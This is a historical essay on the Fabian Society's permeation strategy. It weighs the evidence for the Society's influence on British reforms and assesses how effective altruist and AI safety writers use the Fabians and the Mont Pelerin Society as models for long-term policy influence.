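# The Fabian Society as a model for long-term influence on AI policy

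## What the Fabian Society was and how its members say it worked

The Fabian Society is a British socialist organisation that began in London in 1884 and sought reform by supplying ideas, facts and trained people to those already in power. Writers in and around effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good, cite it as proof that a small intellectual group can change policy over decades. A few of them extend the lesson to AI governance, the laws, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Whether the Society's history supports that lesson depends first on what its members did. The main source is *The History of the Fabian Society* (Pease, 1916), written by Edward Pease, a founder who served as the Society's secretary for twenty-five years.

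### From a drawing room to a policy

In the autumn of 1883 Thomas Davidson, a Scottish lecturer on ethics who had settled in America, gathered some young Londoners to discuss a Fellowship of the New Life, whose members would perfect their characters and perhaps live communally. Several of them cared more about poverty than about character, and they founded the Fabian Society on 4 January 1884 at Pease's lodgings, where they passed their own resolutions by ten votes to four. The Fellowship continued separately, with about a hundred members, until 1898.

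Frank Podmore, a Post Office clerk, proposed the Society's name in honour of Fabius, the Roman general who wore down Hannibal by delay. The first Fabian tract carried a motto, which Podmore apparently invented, about waiting as Fabius did and then striking hard. The novelist H. G. Wells, who was a member for a time, later objected that Fabius never did strike hard. Pease answers that the founders did not yet know where to strike and meant to use the delay for study.

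Most members were civil servants or clerks in private offices. W. L. Phillips, a house-painter and the only manual worker among the early members, is said to have drafted the first tract. The people who made the Society well known joined over the next two years. Bernard Shaw, then unknown, joined in 1884. Sidney Webb and Sydney Olivier, colleagues at the Colonial Office, joined in 1885, as did the orator Annie Besant, and Graham Wallas followed in 1886. These five wrote *Fabian Essays in Socialism* (1889) with Hubert Bland and William Clarke, and Pease calls the seven the Essayists.

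The Fabians are remembered for gradualism, the view that a long series of lawful reforms can transform a society without revolution. But in Tract 41, his 1892 history of the Society, Shaw recalls that in 1885 members still talked of a great smash-up, followed by complete socialism. The matter came to a vote in September 1886, when Besant and Bland moved that socialists should organise as a political party. William Morris, the poet and designer, moved a rider against entering Parliament, arguing that no parliamentary party could avoid compromise. The resolution passed by 47 to 19 and the rider was defeated by 40 to 27, though visitors voted as well as members. From then on the Fabians argued that socialism was already arriving gradually, through factory acts and town gasworks, and that their job was to extend such reforms.

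### Permeation

The Fabians pursued lawful reform through permeation, which meant getting their ideas adopted by people already in a position to act, whatever their party, and seeing that those people carried them out. Margaret Cole, a Fabian of a later generation, describes the practice in *The Story of Fabian Socialism* (1961). She says it was mainly "honeycombing", or converting key persons either to socialism as a whole or to some item of the current Fabian programme. A key person was anyone who could take action or influence others who could. Such people did not have to join the Society, and often it was better that they did not, so long as Fabians instructed and advised them, at first or even second hand. Fabians also "followed up" on decisions. If a town council passed a resolution to use a power that Parliament had left optional, they kept at it until the resolution took effect.

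Cole also describes the dream behind the practice, in which every cabinet minister, senior official and leading industrialist would have an anonymous, well-trained Fabian beside him. She adds that it never came true. Tract 70, a policy statement that Shaw drafted in 1896, describes a more modest role for the Society, which did not ask the English people to join it and did not expect to carry out the steps towards socialism itself.

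Permeation depended on access. Pease explains that the Liberals were easy to permeate because most Fabians belonged or had belonged to their party. Fabians could not permeate the Conservatives in the same way, since they had no footing in the party's organisation and most Conservatives detested their proposals. Only people eligible to join a trade union could permeate it. Access did not guarantee results. In 1893 a Liberal government promised to be a model employer and then did little, and Shaw and Webb attacked it in an article, "To Your Tents, O Israel", which urged the unions to raise £30,000 and run fifty parliamentary candidates of their own. Pease dates the end of simple permeation of the Liberal Party to that article.

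### The working method

The Fabians began by compiling statistics. In *Facts for Socialists* (1887), Webb quoted recognised economists and statisticians to show, without relying on Marx, that most of the wealth produced each year went to a small part of the population. For *Facts for Londoners* (1889), which ran to fifty-five pages and sold for sixpence, he had to find the figures one by one, often in unpublished sources.

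The Society turned figures into tracts slowly and collectively. The executive committee and all the members criticised each tract in proof, and at a members' meeting the author had to justify, amend or delete any passage that someone challenged. A single manifesto of 20,000 words drew marked proofs or letters from 134 members in 1900. Shaw and Webb did most of the polishing. Until late 1892, no tract carried its author's name on the title page.

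Members learned public speaking through practice. The Society met every fortnight for a lecture and discussion, and in Tract 41 Shaw describes years of other meetings that were small and dull. He lectured every Sunday on some subject he wanted to teach himself, and he held office in an amateur parliament where a mock Fabian ministry had to draft its proposals as bills. In the year to March 1889, thirty-one lecturers reported a total of 721 lectures. Three years later, the members' annual total was 3,339.

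People with that training could stand for school boards, parish vestries and councils. Besant and the clergyman Stewart Headlam won seats on the London School Board in 1888. The Society gave free expert advice by letter on points of law, both to those in office and to anyone else who wrote in. It also sold penny guides to new acts of Parliament, and its guide to the Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 sold over 120,000 copies in its first year. Fabians also set up institutions meant to outlast any campaign. Henry Hutchinson, a retired magistrates' clerk from Derby, left between £9,000 and £10,000 to trustees who followed Webb's lead, and they used part of it to start the London School of Economics.

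The Society combined these methods in London's local government, though not in so tidy an order. Before the first London County Council election, in 1889, it circulated a printed list of questions for candidates, and Pease reports that a large majority of the winners had agreed with its programme. *Facts for Londoners*, published that summer, gave evidence that private companies still ran the capital's water, gas, trams and docks while other cities owned theirs. The Society turned parts of it into leaflets, and Webb restated the case in a Liberal weekly and then in a book, *The London Programme* (1891). Lecturers presented it at Liberal and Radical working men's clubs, where the Society announced nine courses and fifteen single lectures for October 1891 alone. At the 1892 election, six members of the Society won seats and a seventh became an alderman. Webb, who had to resign from the Colonial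 Office, followed up by chairing the council's Technical Education Board for eight years.

Pease thinks the policy of the Progressives, the council's ruling party, became largely the same as the Society's, but he declines to say how much of that was the Society's doing. He also rejects a legend, current in his day mainly in the United States, that the Fabians caused the spread of municipal ownership in Britain. The big provincial cities had taken over gas and water earlier because it was convenient and profitable. He is not sure whether the Fabians helped or hindered municipal ownership in London, because once they had labelled publicly owned tramways as socialism, opponents of socialism had a reason to fight such projects.

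Shaw tells a less flattering story about the Newcastle Programme, a list of reforms that the National Liberal Federation adopted in 1891. Webb wrote out the resolutions. Shaw, who had talked his way onto the executive of a local Liberal association, moved them at a meeting of fewer than twenty people, turning over Webb's pages in batches without reading most of them aloud. The Liberal candidate for the district seconded them. That night a report went to the *Star*, a newspaper with Fabians on its staff, of an admirable speech the candidate had never made. Pease says openly that the wider campaign aimed to make the public want the programme and "to make it appear that they wanted it". Anyone who takes the Society as a model needs to either accept this part of its method or explain why they leave it out.

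The Society started with very little money, receiving £35 19s. and spending £27 6s. 6d. in the year to March 1886. It had about 150 members when it published *Fabian Essays* from a private house just before Christmas 1889. The first thousand copies sold within a month, and sales reached some 27,000 by about September 1891. The Society distributed 98,349 tracts in the year to March 1891 and 378,281 the following year, most of them leaflets. Membership had reached 361 by the spring of 1891 and peaked at 2,804 in 1913. This reach is remarkable for a body of that size, but the figures don't show how many readers changed their minds, still less whether the publications influenced legislation.

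### Why members thought it worked

Pease names an early start as one of the two main causes of the Society's success. He says that because it existed before any other definitely socialist body in England, it never had to ask the working-class societies for recognition, which he is sure they would have refused to a middle-class latecomer. His own account weakens the claim that the Society came first. He dates the Democratic Federation, led by H. M. Hyndman, to 1881 and says it had published a manifesto called *Socialism Made Plain* by about 1883. The Fabians came first only if the Federation doesn't count as definitely socialist until August 1884, when it added "Social" to its name, and the Fabians themselves did not use the word "socialism" in a tract until 1885.

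The other cause, which Pease considers the chief one, is the Essayists. Four of them (Webb, Shaw, Wallas and Olivier) worked for years in what he calls an intellectual partnership, and two or more of them were together nearly every evening. He also says that the group came together almost by accident. Webb and Shaw joined within nine months of each other, and an organisation that copies the Fabians' lecture list cannot arrange for two such people to join it.

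In his 2018 *Book Review* of Pease's history, the blogger Scott Alexander draws a longer list of causes from the book and gives respectability a prominent place. He relies on a passage by Shaw that Pease reprints from Tract 41. Shaw counted the Society's handsome invitation cards and well-printed tracts among its merits because they broke the link in people's minds between revolution and shoddy printing. Alexander takes this to mean that looking respectable was itself a form of activism for a cause still outside polite discussion. Respectability was also practical, since civil servants and clerks could keep their jobs while lecturing and writing tracts, but not while joining in the Social Democrats' kind of agitation.

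The Society also tolerated disagreement. It asked members to accept a short statement of socialist aims and disclaimed any distinctive opinion on marriage, religion or art. The hardest test was the South African War. In February 1900 the members voted by post, 259 to 217, against making any pronouncement on imperialism in relation to the war. About fifteen resigned together, including Ramsay MacDonald, a future prime minister. Pease is certain that any other decision would have destroyed the Society. He is probably right, but staying together meant remaining officially silent, for the moment, on the largest political question of the day.

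*Book Review* also notes how disorganised the Society looks in Pease's account, and Alexander wonders how much of this is Pease's temperament. Plenty of episodes support the impression. The best-received paper at the 1886 conference came from a stranger who was more interested in building harbours. An early committee on the Poor Law seems never to have finished its report. Besant left abruptly in 1890 for Theosophy, a spiritual movement. Hutchinson made Webb his executor though he hardly knew him. Yet Pease also records bills paid on time, lectures booked by the hundred and proofs corrected line by line. The Society was lucky mostly in who joined and who gave money, but its members seem to have done the routine work doggedly.

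### Insiders as witnesses

Pease was well placed to know this, though less so than his title suggests. He lived in Newcastle from 1886 to 1890, when the policy took shape, and reconstructed most of that period from the Society's scanty records. Webb and Shaw revised his text, and he accepted some of their additions without marking them. The publisher's note to a reissue of Pease's book calls it almost the only contemporary source for the Society's beginnings, so there are few outside checks. Where insiders' accounts can be compared, they sometimes disagree. Pease writes that the Fabians saw from the first that no armed revolution was likely. Shaw objected that they had begun as bellicose as everyone else, and Pease printed the objection in a footnote without changing his own sentence.

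Members' accounts are still the best available evidence of what the Fabians intended and how they went about it, and they are most believable where they do the members no credit, as with the Newcastle resolutions. The Society's effects are harder to establish from these accounts, because that requires judging its counterfactual influence, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. A member who saw a tract published and then a law passed could not observe an England without the tract. Pease partly concedes this, calling his own opinion of the Society's achievements "necessarily prejudiced" and quoting an Oxford scholar, Ernest Barker, at length instead. He also says the Society interpreted tendencies that had already begun in the country at large. If that is right, some of the reforms on the Fabian list would have happened anyway.

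## Which reforms historians can trace to the Fabians

Historians, unlike the Society's members, can compare what the Fabians asked for with what Parliament did, and then look for other people who wanted the same thing. The most popular argument for the Society's influence leaves out the search for other advocates. *How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, goes through the demands of an 1887 Fabian tract, describes how far British life then was from meeting them, and gives the Fabians much of the credit for how ordinary those demands look today.

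### A list that came true

The Fabian Parliamentary League, a group of Fabians who wanted to apply socialism to current politics, wrote the tract *The True Radical Programme* in answer to a programme the Liberals had just adopted at Nottingham. The League called for salaries for members of Parliament, a progressive tax on unearned incomes, and votes for all adults, including women and paupers. It also wanted free education with at least one good meal a day for children at the state's Board Schools, an eight-hour working day, and councils with the power to acquire land and compete with private firms.

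The League demanded annual parliaments, not just the shorter ones on the forum contributor's list. It also wanted the nation to own the railways, which the list omits. It would have liked to tax unearned incomes at 100 per cent, which it equated with complete nationalisation of the land. Britain has never had annual parliaments or nationalised all its land. Parliament gave miners an eight-hour day in 1908 but never passed the general eight-hour law that the League wanted.

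Payment of MPs did become law, but that is weak evidence of Fabian influence. According to UK Parliament's *The Chartists*, the Chartists, a mass movement for parliamentary reform, made it one of the six aims of their People's Charter in the 1830s, half a century before the Fabian tract. A court case, the Osborne judgment of 1909, revived the demand. In it, the House of Lords barred trade unions from using their funds to support Labour MPs, many of whom, as Sandbrook notes in *Paying British MPs Has Proved an Utter Failure*, were too poor to serve unpaid. In August 1911 David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor, asked the Commons to pay its members £400 a year. He defended the change as a return to the ancient practice of the House, according to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates.

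Pease writes that in 1900 the Fabian Society proposed a union-financed fund to support Labour MPs, and that the new Labour organisation set one up two years later. Judges then outlawed that kind of support, which led to state salaries for MPs. The Fabians may therefore have contributed indirectly to this reform by helping to create the fund, but that is far from persuading Parliament to adopt their programme.

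Votes for all adults took longer. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, along with women over thirty who met a property qualification, but women didn't get it on equal terms until 1928. One reader of the forum post pointed out that John Stuart Mill had called for women's suffrage in Parliament before the Fabians existed. The contributor replied that Mill had been unable to get it enacted and that implementation mattered too. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the Fabians brought about women's suffrage, and the large women's suffrage movement has a much more obvious claim to the credit.

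The Chartists' record is a good check on the argument that a movement deserves credit when its demands become law. They ceased to be a significant force by the late 1840s, yet UK Parliament's *The Chartist Legacy* finds that all but one of their six demands had become law by 1918. Anyone who credits the Fabians because their programme became law would also have to credit the Chartists for some of the same reforms.

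It is also unclear whether the Fabians were the first to propose free schooling or school meals. The Fabian Parliamentary League's tract notes that Lord Randolph Churchill, a Conservative, was already promising free schooling. Pease says that the Social Democratic Federation, the Marxist group led by Hyndman, advocated school meals long before the Fabians, and that the Fabians had thought them impracticable. He seems to have forgotten that the League asked for school meals in 1887. The Society published a plan for them in 1905, and Parliament passed a law on school meals the following year.

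Another reader told the forum contributor that listing the Fabians' goals and showing that they came about does not establish who caused them. Famous members and a tribute from Margaret Cole, herself a Fabian, do not establish it either, the reader added. The reader compared the case to PlayPumps, a charity that installed water pumps driven by children's roundabouts, which had many influential supporters but worked badly. The contributor replied that a forum post had no room for a rigorous causal analysis, but agreed that it should have given more prominence to specific cases, and named the drafting of Labour's 1918 constitution, the Education Act of 1902 and the London School of Economics. These cases are better evidence because each involves a person, a document and a decision that a historian can examine.

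### Two meanings of permeation

Judging such cases requires care with the word "permeation", which Shaw and Webb used for different strategies, according to the historian Mark Bevir. Shaw believed in a struggle between workers and monopolists. He wanted socialists to join Liberal and Radical associations and draw the Radicals out of the Liberal Party into a new workers' party. Webb did not believe in a class war and saw no need for a new party. He wanted experts to show politicians of any party which policies an efficient society required. He told Pease that nothing happened in England without the consent of a small, practical and intellectual class of fewer than 2,000 people in London.

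Most of the early Fabians were closer to Shaw than to Webb. The two men could work together in London, where Shaw saw the Progressives on the County Council as the beginnings of a new party and Webb saw them as a receptive governing group. In national politics their aims conflicted. By 1892 Shaw was telling Fabians that permeation had served its purpose and that it was time for something new, while Webb was trying to keep the Society out of an independent labour party.

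The distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy the Fabians, because the two versions define success differently. Webb's version succeeds if non-socialist governments pass Fabian measures, while Shaw's succeeds if the Fabians helped to create the Labour Party.

### The Education Acts of 1902 and 1903

Education best supports Webb's version. Around 1900, elected school boards ran one set of elementary schools, churches ran another with less money and more than half the children, and county and town councils paid for technical education. The Fabian Society's *The Education Muddle and the Way Out* (1901), largely Webb's work, complained that some places had two or three authorities spending public money on different sorts of schools while others had none. Webb wanted to put all of it under the councils, abolish most school boards and give public money to the church schools.

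Webb first had to win over his fellow Fabians. Graham Wallas and Stewart Headlam, who both sat on the London School Board, fought the plan through a series of members' meetings between 1899 and 1901 and lost. The Society then circulated 20,000 copies of the tract. Pease says officials at Whitehall were so anxious to see it that the Society sent them proofs before publication. When Arthur Balfour's Conservative government brought in its bill in 1902, the Fabians supported it against almost all of the left and proposed amendments on eighteen points. Pease says nearly all of these ended up in the Act. Balfour went further than Webb had thought possible and abolished even the school boards of the largest cities.

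The 1902 Act did not cover London. The forum contributor's "London Education Act of 1902" conflates two laws, which hides the stronger piece of evidence. Some national reform was coming anyway, because the courts had ruled that the London School Board was spending beyond its legal powers and many people already thought single-purpose boards were outdated. Webb had little or nothing to do with the court case. Some historians treat the Fabian tract as the main model for the bill. Others are more doubtful, and Eric Eaglesham's research shows how much of the work was done by Robert Morant, the official who drafted it. Pease himself declines to estimate how far the tract influenced the drafting.

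The London education Act of 1903 is about as close as the record comes to showing a decision that would probably have gone differently without a particular Fabian. The County Council did not want the schools, the School Board opposed its own abolition, and ministers had threatened to hand education to an appointed body like the one that ran the capital's water, with a large role for the boroughs. The Act instead made the County Council responsible, as Webb wished. The Society had proposed thirteen amendments, and the Commons adopted eleven. On the Council, Webb also headed off a campaign of passive resistance to the new law. London's water and docks were moving away from the Council in these years, so the outcome for schools did not simply follow a general trend.

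Manton (2002), in *The 1902 Education Act*, calls the earlier of the two laws "deeply reactionary" because it dismantled a popular system under direct democratic control. Webb's success also lost him much of his support among London's Radicals, many of them Nonconformists who objected to paying for Anglican and Catholic schools.

### The London School of Economics

Historians can clearly trace the London School of Economics to the Fabians. Webb and his fellow trustees opened it in 1895 with part of the Hutchinson bequest. (The forum contributor gives the bequest as £20,000, about twice the figure reported by Pease, who was one of the trustees.) Hutchinson had left the money to advance socialism and directed the trustees to spend it all within ten years. They could have used it to run the Society, but decided that this would only relieve members of their duty to pay those expenses.

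Webb wanted a place where public officials and reformers could learn modern economics and politics. The trustees brought in outsiders from the start and kept no special control. Pease explains that they wanted the best science available and were confident it would support their theories, but thought that if the theories were wrong, it was better to discredit them. Their successors, at least, acted on this view. Friedrich Hayek, one of the twentieth century's best-known critics of socialism, taught at the School in the 1930s and 1940s.

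That independence makes the School the Fabians' clearest achievement but a poor measure of their influence on policy. Its graduates joined governments around the world. The forum contributor cites Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who studied there briefly. Lee later said that he and other colonial students had failed to foresee the problems the British welfare state would cause. To credit the Fabians with what former students did in office, historians would have to show that they adopted Fabian ideas at the School and kept them.

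### The Minority Report of 1909

The Webbs' largest campaign, to abolish the Poor Law, failed. Beatrice Webb, a social researcher who had married Sidney in 1892, sat on a royal commission that examined this system of parish relief and workhouses for the destitute between 1905 and 1909. Most of the commission wanted to reform the system, but Beatrice and a few colleagues signed a Minority Report, which she wrote with Sidney, calling for its abolition. They argued that poverty had causes beyond the individual's character and that the state should guarantee everyone a minimum: food and training for the young, a living wage for those able to work, treatment for the sick and a modest income for the old and disabled.

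The Webbs then did nearly everything a modern campaign would do. They sold 25,000 copies of a Fabian edition of the report, founded a National Committee for the Prevention of Destitution and started a campaign paper, and Labour MPs introduced a bill based on the report. Cole, who is usually sympathetic to the Fabians, says of the National Committee that "it failed". The Liberal government took up neither the majority's recommendations nor the minority's, and the Poor Law survived until 1948.

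The failure is more significant because the same government was passing major social reforms. The *Journal of Liberal History* (2008) lists old-age pensions, national insurance, minimum wages, labour exchanges and school meals, and raises the question of whether the Liberals had given up on the minimal state or were trying to fend off Labour. The forum contributor says that the pensions of 1908 and the insurance of 1911 "echoed Fabian proposals". There is some support for this in the case of pensions. The abstract of McBriar's *Fabian Socialism and English Politics* (1962), one of the standard histories, counts them among the Society's "indirect achievements", along with Poor Law reform and the London School of Economics. National insurance is a bad example, because the Fabians opposed the bill.

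A writer in The New York Review of Books suggests that Edwardian politicians may have used only as much of Beatrice Webb's expertise as they needed to protect themselves. That fits the events of 1909 to 1911 fairly well. Ministers were willing to spend money on the poor, and the Webbs had access to them, but the Webbs could not control which plan the ministers chose.

### The Labour Party and its 1918 constitution

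Shaw's version of permeation points to the Labour Party. Early historians mostly accepted the Fabians' own view that they had given socialism its foothold in Britain and prepared the way for Labour. In the second half of the twentieth century, Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist, and A. M. McBriar led a reaction against this view. Hobsbawm argued that the credit belonged to the Independent Labour Party, which Keir Hardie and others founded in 1893, and that the party took its strategy from working-class Marxists, not the Fabians. In *Right Book Club*, a review for a Marxist journal, Ross (1966) reads McBriar as showing that the Society deserved no credit for Labour's formation and that permeation before 1918 was mostly a "notable failure". Ross's reading is harsher than the abstract of McBriar's book, and Ross had political reasons to welcome the conclusion.

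Pease's account of the party's early years supports the sceptics, perhaps more than he intended. He was the Society's only delegate at the 1900 conference that founded the party, then called the Labour Representation Committee, and he appointed himself to its executive. He represented some 700 members, while the trade unionists beside him represented about 100,000 each. He says his Fabian colleagues showed little interest in the new body.

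Bevir thinks both sides of the debate wrongly treat the Fabians as a single group committed to quiet work among Liberals. Many of them wanted an independent party. Delegates from fifteen local Fabian societies welcomed the idea in February 1892, and several founders of local labour parties, including Robert Blatchford in Manchester, were Fabians. Shaw attended the conference that founded the Independent Labour Party and pressed for union money to pay for candidates. If these people count, the Fabians had a part in Labour's beginnings, though they worked openly with a movement that others were building.

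The Fabian contribution is easier to document from 1918, when Labour adopted a new constitution and a long-term socialist programme. Sidney Webb had a leading part in drafting both, and the constitution committed the party to common ownership of the means of production. Even Ross accepts that the Society influenced Labour's detailed policies from about this point. But Labour would have needed a new constitution whether or not Webb was involved. The war had split the Liberals, Parliament had just trebled the electorate, and Labour's leaders wanted a national organisation that could compete for power. Webb supplied the wording and some of the policies when Labour was looking for them, more than thirty years after he joined the Fabians.

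### The 1945 government and the welfare state

When Labour won its first majority in 1945, voters elected 229 members of the Fabian Society. The new prime minister, Clement Attlee, was also a Fabian, and his government created the National Health Service and a comprehensive system of social insurance. The number of Fabian MPs is not enough to show that the Fabians built the welfare state, though admirers often infer this from it.

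The number of Fabian MPs is weak evidence of the Society's influence on reform. By 1945 the Society had belonged to the Labour Party for decades, and joining it was a natural step for anyone with ambitions in Labour politics. Its rules also prevented it from having a collective policy, so membership did not commit an MP to any measure. An MP might have joined because he already favoured a national health service, and many MPs who never joined voted for one.

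William Beveridge's testimony is more useful. As a young man he worked for the Webbs on the employment side of the Minority Report, and in 1942 he wrote the government report that became the blueprint for post-war social insurance. In a letter to The Spectator (1956) he repeated an earlier remark that his report "stemmed directly from what all of us had imbibed from the Webbs". People who quote that line tend to leave out the rest of the letter, in which Beveridge traces the debt to the idea of a minimum wage, which he thought had grown into the idea of a minimum income when wages failed, but says he cannot speak of this from personal knowledge. He also recalls that when he took his own plan for labour exchanges to the Webbs in 1906, Beatrice rejected it.

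Beveridge's scheme also relied on insurance contributions, which the Fabians had resisted in 1911. He seems to have inherited from them the aim of a national minimum, and perhaps the habit of thinking about poverty as a problem of organisation. This influence is real, but it passed through one man over more than thirty years, during which a world war changed what voters expected from the state. In his preface to *Beatrice and Sidney Webb* (Cole, 1955), Attlee thought the Webbs' influence immensely important but judged that they had overrated wire-pulling.

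The evidence of Fabian influence is better for a smaller, later reform, the independence of the Bank of England. In 1992 Ed Balls, then a journalist, wrote a Fabian pamphlet arguing for it. He went to work for Gordon Brown, who became chancellor in 1997 and gave the Bank control of interest rates within a week. The journalist Robert Peston credits Balls as much as anyone for the decision. The connection between pamphlet and decision is short and easy to follow, though Balls's job with Brown probably mattered more than the Fabians' publishing his pamphlet.

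### Errors and suspicion

The Fabians' methods of persuasion did not protect them from being wrong, and could spread bad ideas among officials as well as good ones. In the 1930s the Webbs toured the Soviet Union and published a long, admiring account of it as a new civilisation, while Stalin's policies were killing millions. Attlee thought they had been misled. Several leading Fabians also favoured eugenics, which aimed to improve the population by controlling who had children. In 1896 Sidney Webb wrote of "degenerate hordes" whom he considered unfit for social life. Such views were common among progressive intellectuals, but they also suited people who believed that experts should plan society.

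The Society's reputation for quiet influence has also made it a target of conspiracy theories. Around the end of 2025, social media users claimed that Fabians were secretly undermining British institutions, after discovering that a judge in a disputed case about a hotel in Epping had been a member. They pointed to Fabians in the cabinet and at the Bank of England, and to the Society's old coat of arms, a wolf in sheep's clothing. *The Fabian Society again*, a rebuttal from the Socialist Party of Great Britain, which has always opposed gradualism, describes an open organisation with about 6,000 members, a website and published rules. The conspiracy theorists, like the Society's keenest admirers, mistook a list of well-placed members for proof of control. The party does criticise the Fabians for appealing to the powerful and winning reforms without the public's understanding, which leaves those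 reforms open to resentment.

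## How AI safety writers use the Fabians and the Mont Pelerin Society

Effective altruists became interested in the Fabians through writing about the Fabians' opponents. Kerry Vaughan's 2016 essay *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* is about the thinkers and organisations around Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman who worked to revive market liberalism. Alexander read it and looked for a similar story on the left, and contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum then read Alexander. Most of these writers were writing about effective altruism as a whole. Explicit applications to AI governance are few, and they are brief or indirect.

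### The comparison from 2016 to 2025

Vaughan claims that the neoliberals rose by planning from outcasts to the dominant school of economics in about forty years, whereas many other movements grow out of particular political events. He advises effective altruists to invest in serious scholarship and promising thinkers, and to consider describing the future they want in openly utopian terms. He doesn't endorse neoliberal policies, and his argument doesn't involve AI. He uses the Fabians mainly as a warning, because he thinks they lost their intellectual independence by founding the Labour Party.

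AI entered the discussion a year later, with Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, whose focus areas included the risks of advanced AI. The report examines field-building, which means deliberately growing a young area of research or advocacy by funding people, posts, courses, meetings and institutions. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good sources were available. They include the neoliberals but not the Fabians. The report is the most direct attempt to draw lessons for AI from this kind of history, though he studied only bioethics thoroughly and calls the rest impressions.

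In 2018 Alexander opened *Book Review* with Vaughan's account of the neoliberals. He was tempted to call them a conspiracy because no other word conveyed their efficiency. He expected the Fabians to have had similar success for the opposite cause, and thought that intellectual movements should study both groups as generals study Napoleon. By the end he was less sure, because the best modern non-profits had already adopted most of the Fabians' practices, and he doubted that many of these were secrets of success. He also stressed that the Fabians had arrived at a very good time to be socialists.

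A reader commented that the essay had seemed to be heading for a parallel with AI. Alexander replied that he had first planned to compare the neoliberals, the Fabians and the AI safety movement, and might still do so. He called the AI safety movement "great", but complained that the rationalists, an overlapping community centred on the website LessWrong, were much worse than the Fabians because they had no real organisation and, until recently, not even good weekly meetings. This is the essay's clearest link between the Fabians and AI safety, though it does not concern policy.

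*The Fabian society was weirdly similar to the EA movement*, a short forum post, mostly quotes passages from Alexander's review that its writer thought sounded like descriptions of effective altruists. Commenters added that the Fabians had founded a university, which some effective altruists were then discussing doing. They also said that the Mont Pelerin Society, the international society of free-market scholars that Hayek convened in 1947, had worked in a similar way.

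Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, later told the forum contributor who had credited the Fabians with the demands of 1887 that "we weren't explicitly inspired by the Fabians". Ord thought the founders had no doubt absorbed some Fabian influence indirectly, and that the two movements shared other influences, such as academia and a polite British sensibility. If a shared background explains much of the likeness between the movements, the likeness is not evidence that either group's methods work.

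The closest recent example comes from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who gave the BBC's annual radio series, the Reith Lectures, in 2025. His third lecture compared the Fabians with the neoliberals and, according to a summary in the Otago Daily Times' *Tempering the power of the machine*, called for fairer taxes and the regulation of technology. He didn't turn to the existential risks of AI until his fourth lecture, so the Fabians were part of his case for regulating technology and only by extension a model for governing AI. The precedents the article gives for resisting an AI arms race are the protests against nuclear weapons and the American temperance movement, which were public campaigns rather than examples of permeation.

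In *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC* (2025), the historian Lawrence Goldman attacks Bregman's history. He notes that elementary schooling was already compulsory by the early 1880s and that supporters of women's suffrage had tried to amend the Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884, so these ideas did not need the Fabians to rescue them from obscurity. He is less reliable on working hours, since the Tyneside engineers he credits with an eight-hour day in 1871 had won a nine-hour one. He also quotes the socialist R. H. Tawney, who wrote in 1912 that the Fabians seemed to think they could "trick statesmen into a good course of action, without changing their principles". This is a serious worry for AI governance too, because officials who adopt a safety rule without accepting the reasons for it have little cause to defend it once it becomes expensive.

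### From Mont Pelerin to Thatcher and Reagan

Vaughan and Alexander treat the neoliberal case as the pattern and fit the Fabians to it. In 1938 twenty-six thinkers met in Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann and to look for a middle way between laissez-faire and socialism. They started an organisation, but the war interrupted its work. Hayek tried again in February 1944, when he proposed an international society of liberal thinkers in a talk at Cambridge. That year he also published *The Road to Serfdom*, in which he warned that central planning leads to tyranny.

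In April 1947, thirty-six scholars, most of them economists, met at Mont Pelerin in Switzerland at Hayek's invitation. They formed a society for discussion among themselves that would avoid public relations and propaganda. Vaughan presents the meeting as part of a long strategy, but in *Mont Pèlerin 1947*, Caldwell (2020) quotes Hayek telling the participants that it was "purely accidental that we managed to get funds for this conference".

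Hayek set out his strategy in "The Intellectuals and Socialism" (1949), which Vaughan summarises with the help of a neoliberal booklet. Hayek thought socialism was winning because socialists had won over the intellectuals, meaning journalists, teachers, novelists and others who pass scholars' ideas on to the public. He wanted liberals to learn from the socialists. Scholars would develop liberal ideas, intellectuals would spread them, and politicians would follow years later, when the ideas seemed obvious. He believed socialists owed the intellectuals' support to "their courage to be Utopian", and that liberals needed a utopia of their own.

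Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot who had read *The Road to Serfdom* in a *Reader's Digest* abridgement, was among those who took this advice. He asked Hayek whether he should go into politics, and Hayek told him to reach the intellectuals first. Fisher made his money by bringing factory-farmed chicken to Britain, and in 1955 he founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London. Ralph Harris, a former Conservative Party researcher, became its director in 1957, and Arthur Seldon soon took charge of its publications. Harris and Seldon applied market economics to current problems, much as the Fabian tracts had applied socialism to gas and trams, and did not try to originate big ideas. By 1987 the institute had produced more than 300 publications, and Fisher had helped create 36 similar institutes in 18 countries.

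For two decades few people in power listened to the neoliberals. Harris remembered feeling part of a "scorned, dismissed, heretical minority". The United States stopped converting dollars into gold in 1971, and from 1973 several large economies suffered rising inflation and unemployment together, which the dominant Keynesian theory had supposedly ruled out. Hayek won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1974 and Friedman in 1976. At a Conservative policy meeting in the late 1970s, Margaret Thatcher interrupted a speaker who favoured a middle way, held up a book by Hayek and said, "This is what we believe." She became prime minister in 1979, and Americans elected Ronald Reagan president the following year. Both governments drew heavily on neoliberal economists.

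Friedman described the thinker's role as keeping alternatives available until events force a change. That description also fits Sidney Webb's work on the schools and on Labour's 1918 programme. Neither the Fabians nor the Mont Pelerin Society caused the crises that created demand for their ideas.

Some admirers claim much more. Vaughan reprints a claim from the website of the Atlas Network, which Fisher founded, that without the institute and its imitators there would have been no Thatcher and quite possibly no Reagan. The passage then links Reagan's missile defence programme to the Soviet Union's economic collapse, and presents all of this as the remarkable legacy of one chicken farmer, Fisher. Vaughan gives no evidence for these later steps. The reasoning resembles the claim that the Fabians built the welfare state because so many Labour MPs belonged to the Society.

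### Opposite advice about politics

Writers who cite the Fabians and the neoliberals together seldom mention that the two groups disagreed about how to gain influence. Hayek told his allies to stay out of politics, where he thought they would be stuck in a slow process whose outcome earlier thinkers had already decided. The Fabians drafted resolutions for the Liberals, sat on councils and worked inside the Labour Party from its founding.

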